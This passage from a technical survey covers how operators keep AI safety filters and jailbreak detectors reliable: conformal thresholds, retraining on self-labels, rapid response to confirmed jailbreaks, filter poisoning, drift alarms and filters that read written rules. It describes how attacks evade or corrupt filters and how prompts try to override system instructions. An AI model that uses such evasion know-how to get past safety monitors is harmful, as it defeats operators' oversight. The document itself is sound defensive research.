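Random review solves part of the problem. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) adapts ACI by updating only when the outcome is observed and dividing the step by the probability p_t of observing it:

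α_(t+1) = α_t + (γ / p_t)(α − err_t)

Dividing each step by the chance of review makes up for missed updates on average, but it also makes the threshold jump. If reviewers check 2% of responses and γ is 0.01, the effective step is 0.5, and a single error lowers the level by almost 0.5. The operator has to choose a much smaller γ and wait longer for a useful bound. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) also keeps a long-run guarantee with occasional outcomes, while drawing on prior knowledge. But the division fails for any response that has no chance of review, and blocked responses usually have none.

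One way to learn about blocked items is to release some at random. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) considers this for decisions such as lending and warns that it can hurt people, for example by giving them loans they cannot repay. A chatbot's operator can more safely show a random sample of withheld drafts to reviewers instead of users. But if the filter stops the prompt before the model responds, there is no draft to review.

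*PinSieve* (2026) describes a content-review system in which people usually label the items it escalates, but most items it passes automatically get no label. To estimate the miss rate, the operator audits some passed items with known probabilities and weights each by the inverse of its audit probability, so a violation with a 1% chance of being audited counts as 100. A single violation found in an item that was unlikely to be audited can change the estimate a lot, so the system caps extreme weights.

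*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) uses appeals and user reports to set lower limits on the number of errors, even though they don't sample cases with known probabilities. If appeals overturn 40 different blocks, at least 40 blocks were wrong, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. Similarly, removals that follow user reports give a minimum number of misses. The reviewer has to apply the same rules to the same evidence as the original decision, so a reversal under a newly loosened rule doesn't count.

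The hardest case is a system that never learns the outcomes of its own decisions. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) let such a system either decide on an item or hand it to a person for a label. Over a run of length T, the system hands over a random T^(−1/3) share of items and uses the labels to estimate how each candidate threshold would have performed. Each handover carries a penalty, which discourages too many handovers.

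The expected share of items on which the system decides and its prediction includes the correct answer is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3),

where M is the number of candidate thresholds and β now stands for the chosen target. Over a million items with 32 thresholds, people label about 10,000, and the share could fall 4.7 percentage points short of the target. Reducing the shortfall to 0.1 points would take about 100 billion items. The method therefore suits broad triage better than a strict limit on rare harm.

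Skalse and colleagues tested the method on safety prompts that a small classifier sorted into 14 categories, including one for safe prompts. Rewriting the prompts to disguise their intent lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79% to 59%. With 64 thresholds and a target setting of 75%, the method gave an average of three possible categories per disguised prompt and included the right one 72% of the time. ACI gave shorter lists at the same accuracy, using a label for every item. The difference was small given that the new method used labels for only about 5% of items. The guarantee assumes that the method's decisions do not affect which prompts come next, which is false when a user rephrases a request after a refusal.

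### Limiting risk among released responses

For some operators, a long-run average over all decisions is the wrong target. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, give the example of a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of a medical assistant's released answers to fail an automatic check. A bad first week would still be unacceptable if few answers failed over the whole quarter, and the failure rate should include only released answers.

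Their method tests 15 candidate thresholds with imaginary bets, in the manner of the martingale monitors for drift. For each output that a threshold would release, its money is multiplied by

1 − λ(f − α),

where f is 1 if the output fails the check and 0 if it passes, and λ is a stake chosen before the result is known. Passes increase the money and failures reduce it, so large winnings are strong evidence that the threshold is safe. The system certifies a threshold when its money reaches a set amount, then uses the most permissive certified threshold. Until it has certified one, it withholds everything.

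With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the following holds at every moment:

failure rate among released outputs ≤ α + ν̄ + c₁√(L/N) + c₂L/N

N is the number of outputs released so far, L is ln(1/δ) + ln ln(eN + e), and c₁ and c₂ are constants whose values the theorem does not specify. The last two terms shrink as the system releases more outputs. Early on they can be large, so the theorem does not guarantee the hospital a rate below 5% from the first day.

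The drift term ν̄ does not shrink by itself. The operator divides time into periods and sets a drift budget for each, the most that drift could raise the failure rate at a previously safe threshold. ν̄ is the average of these budgets over released outputs. With a budget of two percentage points, the hospital's limit becomes 7% plus the other terms. The budget has to cover the real drift, which nobody knows in advance. Khosravi and Huo suggest starting from zero, the value they used in their experiments.

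The proof also assumes that the model and its confidence score stay fixed until each outcome is known, and that more permissive thresholds never have lower failure rates. The most demanding assumption is that the highest safe threshold does not drop during a period. If fraud becomes harder to recognise halfway through, an existing certificate stays in force even though it is no longer justified. Restarting at scheduled times removes old certificates, but the system then needs roughly 100 to 400 items to certify a threshold again.

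Missing feedback matters less here because the automatic check also runs on withheld outputs. Without those results, the system would stay at its current threshold because it could never certify a more permissive one. Checking only a random share of outputs keeps the guarantee but slows certification. If a tenth of outputs are checked, certification takes about ten times as long. The guarantee assumes that the check is correct and excludes harms that the check doesn't cover. Extending the method to a language model judge that makes mistakes remains an open problem.

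Khosravi and Huo compared ten methods on eight benchmarks in fields such as medicine, law and finance, with error limits from 5% to 25%. Their own method never exceeded the limit and released between 29% and 72% of outputs. ACI exceeded the limit in every run. This is unsurprising because its guarantee applies to a long-run average over all decisions.

In tests with deliberately difficult orderings, Conformal Selective Acting stayed within the limit in all 160 runs, but this protection meant releasing nothing in 9 of the 16 settings. ACI always released something but broke the limit in 135 runs. Those nine settings contradict the abstract's claim that the new method achieves "non-refusing deployment on every cell".

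Certification may take too long for rare harms. With δ = 0.05 and a 5% limit, the paper's betting rule needs about 2,300 consecutive passes to certify a threshold from scratch. With a 0.1% limit, it needs about 6.4 million. Using the largest stake the algorithm allows would reduce that to about 12,800 consecutive passes.

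## Retraining safety filters as attacks and traffic change

Adjusting the threshold doesn't help against a new kind of attack that scores like ordinary conversation, so the operator has to retrain the filter. Filters are easier to retrain than the models they guard because they are smaller and have only one job. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a production filter with 1.7 billion weights that takes about six hours to retrain on eight GPUs. By contrast, the safety training of deployed models is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, according to *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025). The developer can judge a new version of the filter largely by its missed attacks and its over-blocking, whereas a change to the main model can affect everything from its arithmetic to its tone. If the new filter performs badly, the operator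 can switch back to the old one.

### A detector that labels its own training data

Piet and colleagues built a dated collection of 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign ones, covering February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat. The researchers checked about 900 of the jailbreaks by hand, and these come mainly from online forums. They generated the other 3,000 by drawing ten a day from 76 templates on a jailbreak-sharing website, favouring templates that were popular or gaining votes at the time.

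The researchers trained a detector, based on a Llama model with three billion weights, on the first month of data and left it unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They then compared it with two detectors that they retrained every week, one on correct labels for every prompt and the other on labels it had assigned itself.

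| Detector | Jailbreaks missed at a 1% false positive rate | Jailbreaks missed at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Retraining the detector on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on correct ones, so nobody had to label anything after the first month. In the last month of data, the self-trained detector still missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks at either false positive rate.

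The dataset may make this look easier than it would be in practice. Each template appears about 40 times on average, with a different harmful request each time, so a detector that has learned a template should easily recognise later copies. The results at the stricter setting also depend on very few prompts, because a 0.1% false positive rate allows at most about 20 false alarms in the whole collection.

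### Why self-training works until attacks jump

Self-training repeats a short cycle:

1. People label the first month's prompts, and the developer trains a detector on them.
2. The detector labels every prompt that arrives in the following week as a jailbreak or benign.
3. The developer adds these prompts to the training set and treats the labels as correct.
4. The developer trains a new detector on the whole set and uses it for the next week.

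*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives the retraining step as a formula. The new detector is the function f that minimises

Σ ℓ(f(x), f_old(x)),

where the sum covers the new prompts and ℓ penalises disagreement with the old detector's labels. The correct labels appear nowhere in the formula.

Suppose a detector retrains each week on its own labels and recognises any attack within one unit of those it has trained on. If attacks move half a unit each week, it labels them correctly, and after ten weeks it recognises attacks five units from the original ones. If attacks instead move two units in one week, the detector labels them benign, and retraining raises its confidence in the wrong label.

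The method can fail even when change is gradual. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves a limit on how fast errors can grow, but only if a clear margin separates the classes, each class's share of the data stays constant and each shift is small. The paper also constructs cases that meet these conditions in which the loss, a measure of error, doubles every two steps. A loss of 1% could reach 16% after ten steps and 50% after fourteen. In these cases, retraining leaves the classifier unchanged while the data keep shifting.

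Piet and colleagues also found conditions in which self-training failed. When they began with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, more than the 2.0% missed by a detector that was never retrained. It missed fewer than the never-retrained detector at a 0.3% false positive rate (2.7% against 4.5%), but that advantage disappeared when they retrained only every two months. A detector retrained on correct labels missed 0.2% to 0.4% at that rate, however often they retrained it.

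Self-training also worked poorly for detectors that need less compute. When the researchers trained only a small classification layer on top of a frozen model, self-training raised the share of missed jailbreaks from 3.6% to 4.4% at a 1% false positive rate. Training on correct labels lowered it to 0.1%, so the layer could learn to detect the new attacks, but its own labels were not accurate enough to train it.

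### Attacks unlike the old ones

To catch sudden changes, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that examines what a prompt does instead of its wording. It starts with prompts that drew a harmful response, then tests whether the same framing also makes a model comply with other harmful requests. At a 1% false positive rate, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful responses and 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts.

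The second detector caught 51% and 79% of the successful attempts for two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from the dataset, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. If the self-trained detector had labelled these attacks for its next retraining, it would have marked most of them as benign. But the second detector needs to see the model's response, so it can't block an attack in advance. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts, who could then add correctly labelled examples to the training set.

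The study assumes that the correct label of a prompt never changes, so it doesn't cover changes to the safety rules. If a bank forbids fund recommendations in March, a filter that trains on its own labels will keep labelling them by February's rule and retraining on those labels every week. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. Real attackers can keep changing a prompt until it gets through, so attacks may change faster than they did in this dataset. The dataset also leaves out attacks spread over several messages.

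### Learning from a few confirmed attacks

A filter that misses a new attack needs correct labels from another source. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how few examples would be enough. They took one successful example from each of six families of jailbreak and had a language model write up to 1,000 variants per family. They then fine-tuned a filter on the variants and ordinary prompts. Averaged over three chatbots, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for the same kinds of attack and by 93.6% for modified versions, while refusals of ordinary prompts rose only slightly. Without the variants, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

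Peng and colleagues caution that rapid response may not be enough when a single model output can cause serious harm. It works better when an attacker needs many outputs, because the operator then has time to notice and fix the weakness.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) also automated the discovery of new attacks. Their filter, with only 137 million weights, updates itself when a prompt looks unlike its training data. It typically needed two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack. However, a harmful request in ordinary language may not look unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested this method on misinformation about territorial disputes, no prompt triggered an update.

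The strongest evidence on fast updates comes from Ming and colleagues' description of the production filter at Sangfor, a technology company in Shenzhen. Staff first confirm a new weakness and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless but similar in style or subject. After automated checks, the system keeps every example that the current filter classifies wrongly or with low confidence, along with some easy ones. It retrains the filter from its original base model on all the examples kept so far. The new version can go live if its F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one.

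An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. These figures exclude the time before anyone noticed the attack. From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data.

The researchers studied six of the threats in detail. The filter's F1 scores on them rose from between 22% and 84% to between 96% and 99%. On gambling requests, for example, the original filter missed 57% of harmful prompts and blocked 18% of harmless ones, while the updated filter missed 1.1% and blocked 1.5%. On six general safety benchmarks, the final version scored higher than the original on five and 0.2 points lower on the other.

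Some of the study's authors work for Sangfor, and the main test sets come from the company's traffic. The study shows that the filter can quickly learn a threat once staff have identified it, but does not report whether the overall violation rate fell.

The choice of training examples also affects how well a retrained filter works. When Ming and colleagues trained the filter only on new examples that were hard for it to classify, its F1 score was eight or nine points lower on both threats they tested. *DriftGuard* also uses a mix, with 60% likely misses, 25% likely false positives and 15% uncertain cases. In an offline test on a different hate-speech dataset, an update with this mix raised the share of toxic comments caught from 71% to 85%. The gain on later Civil Comments data was smaller, from 84.5% to 87.8%.

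Those updates used correct labels, but a filter's own labels are least reliable on hard examples. When Piet and colleagues self-trained their detector on only the most uncertain half of the data, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 2.2% at a 1% false positive rate. An operator with a limited labelling budget should probably use it to label the uncertain cases and let the filter label the easy ones.

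Fast updating also creates a new risk. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can corrupt a filter through the attack examples it learns from. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation step partly for this reason. While a new filter is being trained, the operator can add examples of safe behaviour to the main model's input. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025), four such examples reduced the average attack success rate on three open models to below 10%.

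### Correcting a filter's verdicts

A filter can also fail because its developer and its operator define harm differently. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) correct such a filter without changing its weights. Their method, RCV, estimates whether each verdict is wrong under the operator's policy and reverses those that probably are.

Every mistaken "safe" verdict is a missed violation, while every mistaken "unsafe" verdict is a case of over-blocking. Because the signs of these two mistakes can differ, RCV trains one probe for each verdict. For a verdict y, the estimated probability that it is correct is

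p_y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_y · z + b_y))),

where z is a list of numbers describing the filter's internal state. The weights w_y and b_y come from examples labelled under the operator's policy. If p_y is below 0.5, RCV reverses the verdict. A single shared probe would have to weigh the same signals in the same way for both kinds of mistake. Separate probes did better in all 60 comparisons, with average gains of 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points depending on the filter and dataset.

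Sandoval and Topcu tested RCV on three filters (Llama-Guard-3, WildGuard and Beaver) and two datasets. GPT-5 nano, a small language model, labelled the examples by applying a written policy. The researchers compared the results with the datasets' human labels, which RCV had not used.

| Filter and dataset | Agreement with the automated judge | Share of missed violations caught | Over-blocking | Agreement with human labels |
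|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% to 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% to 8.0% | 89.2% to 92.2% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% to 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% to 6.7% | 91.7% to 92.3% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% to 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% to 8.8% | 81.3% to 91.6% |
| Llama-Guard-3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% to 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% to 2.6% | 95.0% to 94.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% to 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% to 2.6% | 98.7% to 95.7% |
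| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% to 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% to 2.8% | 90.3% to 93.8% |

Agreement with the judge rose in all six cases, but agreement with the human labels fell in two. WildGuard's disagreements with the human labels on WildGuardMix rose from 1.3% to 4.3% of items. The judge agreed with the human labels only 92% to 93% of the time, and RCV generally moved the filters towards that level, which helps weak filters but can harm strong ones.

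Some of the disagreement may be intentional, because the written policy also prohibits responses that agree to help with a harmful request but give no harmful content, and the human annotators may not have applied that rule. Two filters that had never learned the rule enforced it much better with RCV. An operator should still have people label some examples under its own policy before letting an automated judge override a good filter.

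### Alarms and repairs

RCV also uses its estimates to detect drift without new labels. For each kind of verdict, it counts how often the estimated probability of being correct falls below 0.5 and how often it falls below 0.95. A cumulative-sum alarm follows each of the four counts. After each item, its total becomes

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + g_t),

where g_t is ln(p₁/p₀) if the estimate is low and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it is not. Here p₀ is the normal rate of low estimates and p₁ is a higher rate that the operator wants to detect. With rates of 5% and 10%, each low estimate adds 0.69 and every other item subtracts 0.05. The total tends to stay low at the normal rate and to climb at the higher one, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a set level.

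Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm on Llama-Guard-3 with ten simulated campaigns, each based on a category of harm that they had left out of the probes' training. They added the new material to recorded traffic, steadily raising its share up to 30%. The alarm detected all ten campaigns in each of ten runs. At detection, the new material made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. By that point, about 7,300 items had arrived since the campaign began, roughly 420 of them from the new category.

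The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no drift. A simpler monitor that compared the filter's scores with past scores also detected all the campaigns, at a median of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms. The probes therefore warned slightly earlier but raised more false alarms.

After an alarm, the operator labels 300 new items, refits the probes and tests them on another 300. The repair passes if, compared with before the drift, the share of violations caught is down by no more than five percentage points and over-blocking is up by no more than five. If the repair fails, the operator can add 300 more training labels up to three times, for a maximum of 1,500 labels in all. If that isn't enough, the operator fine-tunes the filter as a last resort.

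In a separate experiment, 79 of 100 episodes of drift ended in an accepted repair within this budget, 64 of them at the first attempt. But the share of violations caught improved in only 44 of the 79, stayed the same in 27, and fell in 8. Many of the accepted repairs therefore only confirmed that the system still met the standard. Because the test set had only 300 items, the measured share also had a standard error of three to seven points, about as large as the permitted drop. With as many labels as the dataset could supply, 87 episodes passed.

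Sandoval and Topcu tried fine-tuning on one of the failed episodes, which took about six minutes on one GPU. The fine-tuned filter caught 6.3 percentage points more violations but also blocked more harmless items, and on a larger test set it exceeded the over-blocking limit in four of five runs. With refitted probes, it passed all five. But the original filter with refitted probes also passed the larger test, so the small test sample may have caused the earlier failure, and the fine-tuning may have been unnecessary.

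All these campaigns introduced one category at a time on a fixed schedule, in single-exchange English conversations. Live traffic may change in several ways at once. When the researchers ran campaigns one after another, the system made up to four repairs in a row. After each repair, it treated the new mix of traffic, including attacks, as normal. In two of the five sequences, a later campaign never set off the alarm. Nobody labels items without an alarm, so the operator would not know whether that campaign had done harm.

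## Changing the safety rules without retraining the model

When a bank forbids its chatbot from recommending funds, every stored fund recommendation labeled "permitted" becomes mislabeled. Suppose the bank's filter learned from 2,000 such examples, and the bank adds 100 new recommendations labeled as violations. About 95% of the fund recommendations in the training data are still labeled "permitted", so a retrained filter will probably keep allowing them. Collecting more conversations from before the change would make the problem worse.

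The bank could use a filter that takes the written rules as part of its input, or it could store users' corrections and add them to the filter's input. Neither method changes the weights. The bank could also generate training examples from the revised rules, but it would then have to retrain the filter or the main model. Regime-Conditional Verification, which reverses a filter's doubtful verdicts, needs new labels each time the rules change.

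### Filters that read the rules

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary filter is never given the rules and has to infer them from labelled examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take both the rules and the content as input, reason in text, and give a verdict, so an edit to the rules can take effect with the next message. When OpenAI launches new models, it uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, often starting with strict rules and adjusting them as it learns more about the risks.

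OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave the filters several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. These scores are low partly because the scoring was strict. If there were five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. On two public moderation datasets, the open models' F1 scores were between 79% and 83%. OpenAI has also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and it warns that the models' written reasoning may misstate the rules, so operators shouldn't rely on it to explain why the filter blocked something.

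A filter can do well on such tests and still fail to follow a rule that has just changed. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) tested the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model on newly added rules for online shopping. The model caught 64% of violations, and 99% of its flags were correct. When the researchers widened or narrowed existing categories of harm, it caught 95% of violations, but only 52% of its flags were correct.

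Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested in *LPG* whether filters use the rules they are given. They took content that broke a rule, deleted that rule and kept the others, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a filter built for custom rules, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Merely reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points. A bank that lifted its ban on fund recommendations might therefore find that its filter still enforced the ban. *SingGuard* (2026) attributes such failures to filters learning to assign a fixed label based on how the content looks. Its developers trained their filter on the same content under different sets of rules, relabelling the content for each set.

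Models find safety rules much harder to apply when the rules have exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 1,000 conversations with three sets of rules and asked models to name every rule that the conversation broke. The first set contained independent rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third expressed rules with exceptions and conditions through invented concepts. The researchers also asked about one rule at a time. The table gives the share of cases in which a model named all the broken rules and no others.

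| Type of rules | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, all rules at once | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one at a time | GPT-5.5, all rules at once | GPT-5.5, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 47.8% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| With invented concepts | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 12.1% |

These scores understate how well the models would block harm. The average conversation broke about six rules, and a filter that found five of them would still block it. Language models also wrote and labelled the test cases. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they reviewed, so some apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

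Asking about one rule at a time helped the smaller model most, but it would take about 29 calls per conversation for the rules with exceptions. The researchers had also gathered the relevant context for each rule in advance, which an operator would have to do itself. Many errors came from matching words without checking their meaning. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had quoted or denied as the chatbot's own. Models also applied exceptions because one phrase seemed to fit, even when the rest of the conversation ruled them out.

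Filters do better on rules similar to those they trained on. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that its larger model found the complete set of broken rules in 77.1% of examples from the paper's own dataset, and that the model's safety verdicts were 88.4% accurate even with 51 to 100 rules. The paper cautions that these tests do not show that the filter can follow new kinds of rules without further training.

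Reasoning also takes time. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B took about 0.24 seconds per item without reasoning and 8.4 seconds with it. Their filter, which replaces most of the written reasoning with ten internal steps, took 0.75 seconds. OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of a launch's total computing to safety reasoning. It therefore uses small classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner examines, but these can undermine a rule change because they don't take the rules as input. If they look only for violence and self-harm, they won't pass a fund recommendation to Safety Reasoner, even though its rules now include the ban.

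The chatbot can also assess its own conversation, which takes less compute because it has already processed the text. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a short instruction to do this after each response. At a 1% false positive rate, the model flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the assessment comes after the response, it can guide reviewers but cannot stop that response from reaching the user.

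### Rules drawn from user reports

Some standards are hard to write down in advance. Whether an employee may share a client's insurance details with a colleague, for example, depends on who needs to know. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, leave the filter's weights fixed and give it a memory of rules drawn from users' corrections. The memory works in a daily cycle:

1. Users report wrong decisions and say whether the filter should have allowed or refused the request.
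2. At the end of the day, a larger language model turns the new reports into at most three general rules.
3. The system groups similar reported cases. If a group contains both "allow" and "refuse" labels, the system writes local rules about what separates them.
4. For each new request, the system retrieves up to two general and two local rules. It discards general rules with too little evidence and gives the rest to the filter. If no rules remain, the filter decides as it did before.

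The system decides whether a general rule has enough evidence by counting s confirmations and c contradictions. It starts by treating every level of reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After the reports, the rule's reliability follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, and the system uses the lower 5% quantile of that distribution as its confidence. There is then a 95% probability that the true reliability is higher. With no contradictions, the formula is simple:

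confidence = 0.05^(1/(s + 1))

A rule scores 0.22 after one confirmation and 0.87 after twenty, if it has been right every time. The default threshold is 0.55. A rule with no contradictions needs five confirmations to reach it, because four give only 0.549. With one contradiction it needs seven, and with five contradictions about fifteen.

The formal guarantee is weak, since at this threshold it only caps an active rule's expected error at 50%. After five confirmations and no contradictions, the estimated error is about 14%, but this assumes that each report is separate evidence about that rule. LiSA credits a new rule with every report that day that has the same label. Suppose users file nine reports on unrelated matters, requesting refusal in eight and permission in one. Any refusal rule drawn from them starts with eight confirmations and one contradiction, enough to activate it immediately.

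Kim and colleagues tested LiSA in simulated deployments. Two privacy benchmarks, PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+, each supplied 50 requests a day for ten days. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, supplied 60 a day for five days. After each day, they tested the filter on separate examples, 500 for each privacy benchmark and 116 for AgentHarm. The table shows average final F1 scores with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, as the filter.

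| Method | Correct reports | 20% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter without memory | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| General rules only, without a confidence check (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA without the confidence check | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

When the reports were correct, the confidence check made little difference, but removing the local rules lowered LiSA's score to 0.931. When a fifth of the labels were reversed, the confidence check accounted for most of LiSA's advantage over ReasoningBank.

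That test is easier than dealing with real false reports. The simulated users reported only wrong decisions, whereas a user trying to get a block lifted would complain about a correct one. When the researchers reversed a report's label, the report agreed with the filter's mistake, because there are only two labels. They also reversed labels independently, but malicious users can coordinate, and five matching false reports could activate a general rule. Local rules skip the confidence check, so one false report similar to a genuine one could create a local rule, although the filter's input would show how little evidence supported it. An operator could reduce these risks by counting only one report per user and having staff approve any rule that makes the filter more permissive.

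The correct answers in these benchmarks also never change, so the tests show how LiSA learns an unfamiliar standard but not how it handles a revised one. If the standard changed, a general rule with twenty confirmations would stay active until its ninth contradiction, and a contradiction is counted only when someone reports an error. Old and new reports on fund recommendations would also land in the same group with opposite labels. LiSA would then write local rules for both, looking for a difference between cases that differed only in date. The operator therefore has to remove or re-label the affected reports on the day the new rule takes effect. Otherwise the filter could keep applying the old rule, like the AI agents that kept acting on revoked permissions in their memory.

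### Training examples written from the rules

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, retrain the main model without collecting examples by hand. A strong language model reads the rules and writes prompts that invite the model to break them. The model being trained then answers each prompt, once with the rules in its input and once without. For each prompt x, the method calculates

score(x) = ℓ(response without rules) − ℓ(response with rules),

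where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to a response when it does not see the rules. A high score means that the rules would change the model's behaviour a lot, and the method keeps the highest-scoring prompts.

Training then makes the model behave as if the rules were still in its input. The model writes a response without the rules, and a second copy, which has them in its input, assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training penalises the first copy for favouring tokens to which the second assigns a low probability. This took 50 training steps for general safety rules. The next table compares the result with placing the rules in the prompt. Attack success is an average over four sets of harmful requests, and the harmless prompts are ones that look dangerous.

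| Model | Attack success: original / rules in prompt / PolicyAlign | Harmless prompts answered: original / rules in prompt / PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 19.3% / 8.2% / 4.7% | 92.0% / 68.8% / 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% / 19.3% / 7.0% | 94.4% / 85.2% / 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.9% / 7.5% / 3.0% | 96.4% / 82.4% / 90.4% |

PolicyAlign prevented more harmful responses than putting the rules in the prompt, and caused less over-blocking. It also did less damage to the model's abilities than ordinary fine-tuning on safe responses. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a maths test from 53.4% to 40.4%, while the score with PolicyAlign was 54.2%.

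However, these are general safety tests, and none checks whether a model drops an old rule and follows its replacement. PolicyAlign generates only prompts that break the rules, so it suits new prohibitions better than loosened ones. To teach a model that a topic is now allowed, a developer would also need prompts that the old rules prohibited and the new ones permit. The copy that is given the rules can also apply them wrongly, and training would then build that error into the weights. Wu and colleagues assume that the rules are clear, and leave rule versions and conflicts between rules to future work.

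Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers apply the same idea to the filter, so the main model's weights can stay as they are. A written constitution says what to allow and what to block, such as help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. A language model uses it to generate training examples for the filter. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the latest version increases computation by about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first. Most of that reduction comes from the two-stage design and the use of the main model's internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues report that in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, nobody found one method that got detailed answers to all the target questions. The tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and do not measure how well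 a retrained filter follows a revised constitution.

Anthropic also narrowed a filter after releasing Claude Fable 5. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it deliberately launched the model with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company later cut those blocks by about 85% but still barred work such as virology and toxicology.

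*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) trains a filter that checks the actions of AI agents. Over ten rounds, it generates cases from written policies, trains the filter on them, and uses feedback from the filter to shape later cases.

| | Filter that reads the rules | Stored corrections | Generated training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a change takes effect | With the next message | After enough reports and the next daily update | After generation, training and testing |
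| Cost | High for every item if the filter reasons | A search and a longer prompt for each item, plus the daily update | High for each revision, low for each item |
| Main weakness | May ignore or misread the new text | False reports, and old reports that outlast a rule change | Can build a misreading of the rules into the weights |

An operator can combine these methods. When an urgent ban takes effect, a filter that reads the rules can start enforcing it the same day, while the operator generates examples and trains a faster filter to take over.

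### Who can change a rule

Safety rules kept in a text file are easy to edit, so the operator needs to control who can change them. OpenAI lets the developer who runs gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that filter content, choose the rules. It trained the models to put system instructions above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. In one test, a user's message tried to make the model break a system instruction. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the models OpenAI had built them from. OpenAI ran these tests in a chat setting, which is not the filters' intended use, but an operator still should not assume that a filter will ignore instructions hidden in the content it is judging.

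Local rules can also conflict with general ones. LiSA gives the filter both kinds, along with the evidence for each local rule, but sets no order of priority. A local exception based on user reports could therefore override a company-wide ban. The operator can prevent this by stating which rules take priority and by not allowing user-generated exceptions to legal requirements. LiSA allows a stricter confidence threshold for rules that permit requests than for rules that refuse them. However, Kim and colleagues do not claim to have shown that this controls the balance between missed harms and over-blocking, because most surviving rules in their short simulations already had high confidence.

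### Re-labelling and testing after a change

When a rule changes, the operator adds a new verdict to each affected exchange and keeps the old verdict with its rule version, so the operator can still judge past decisions by the rules in force at the time.

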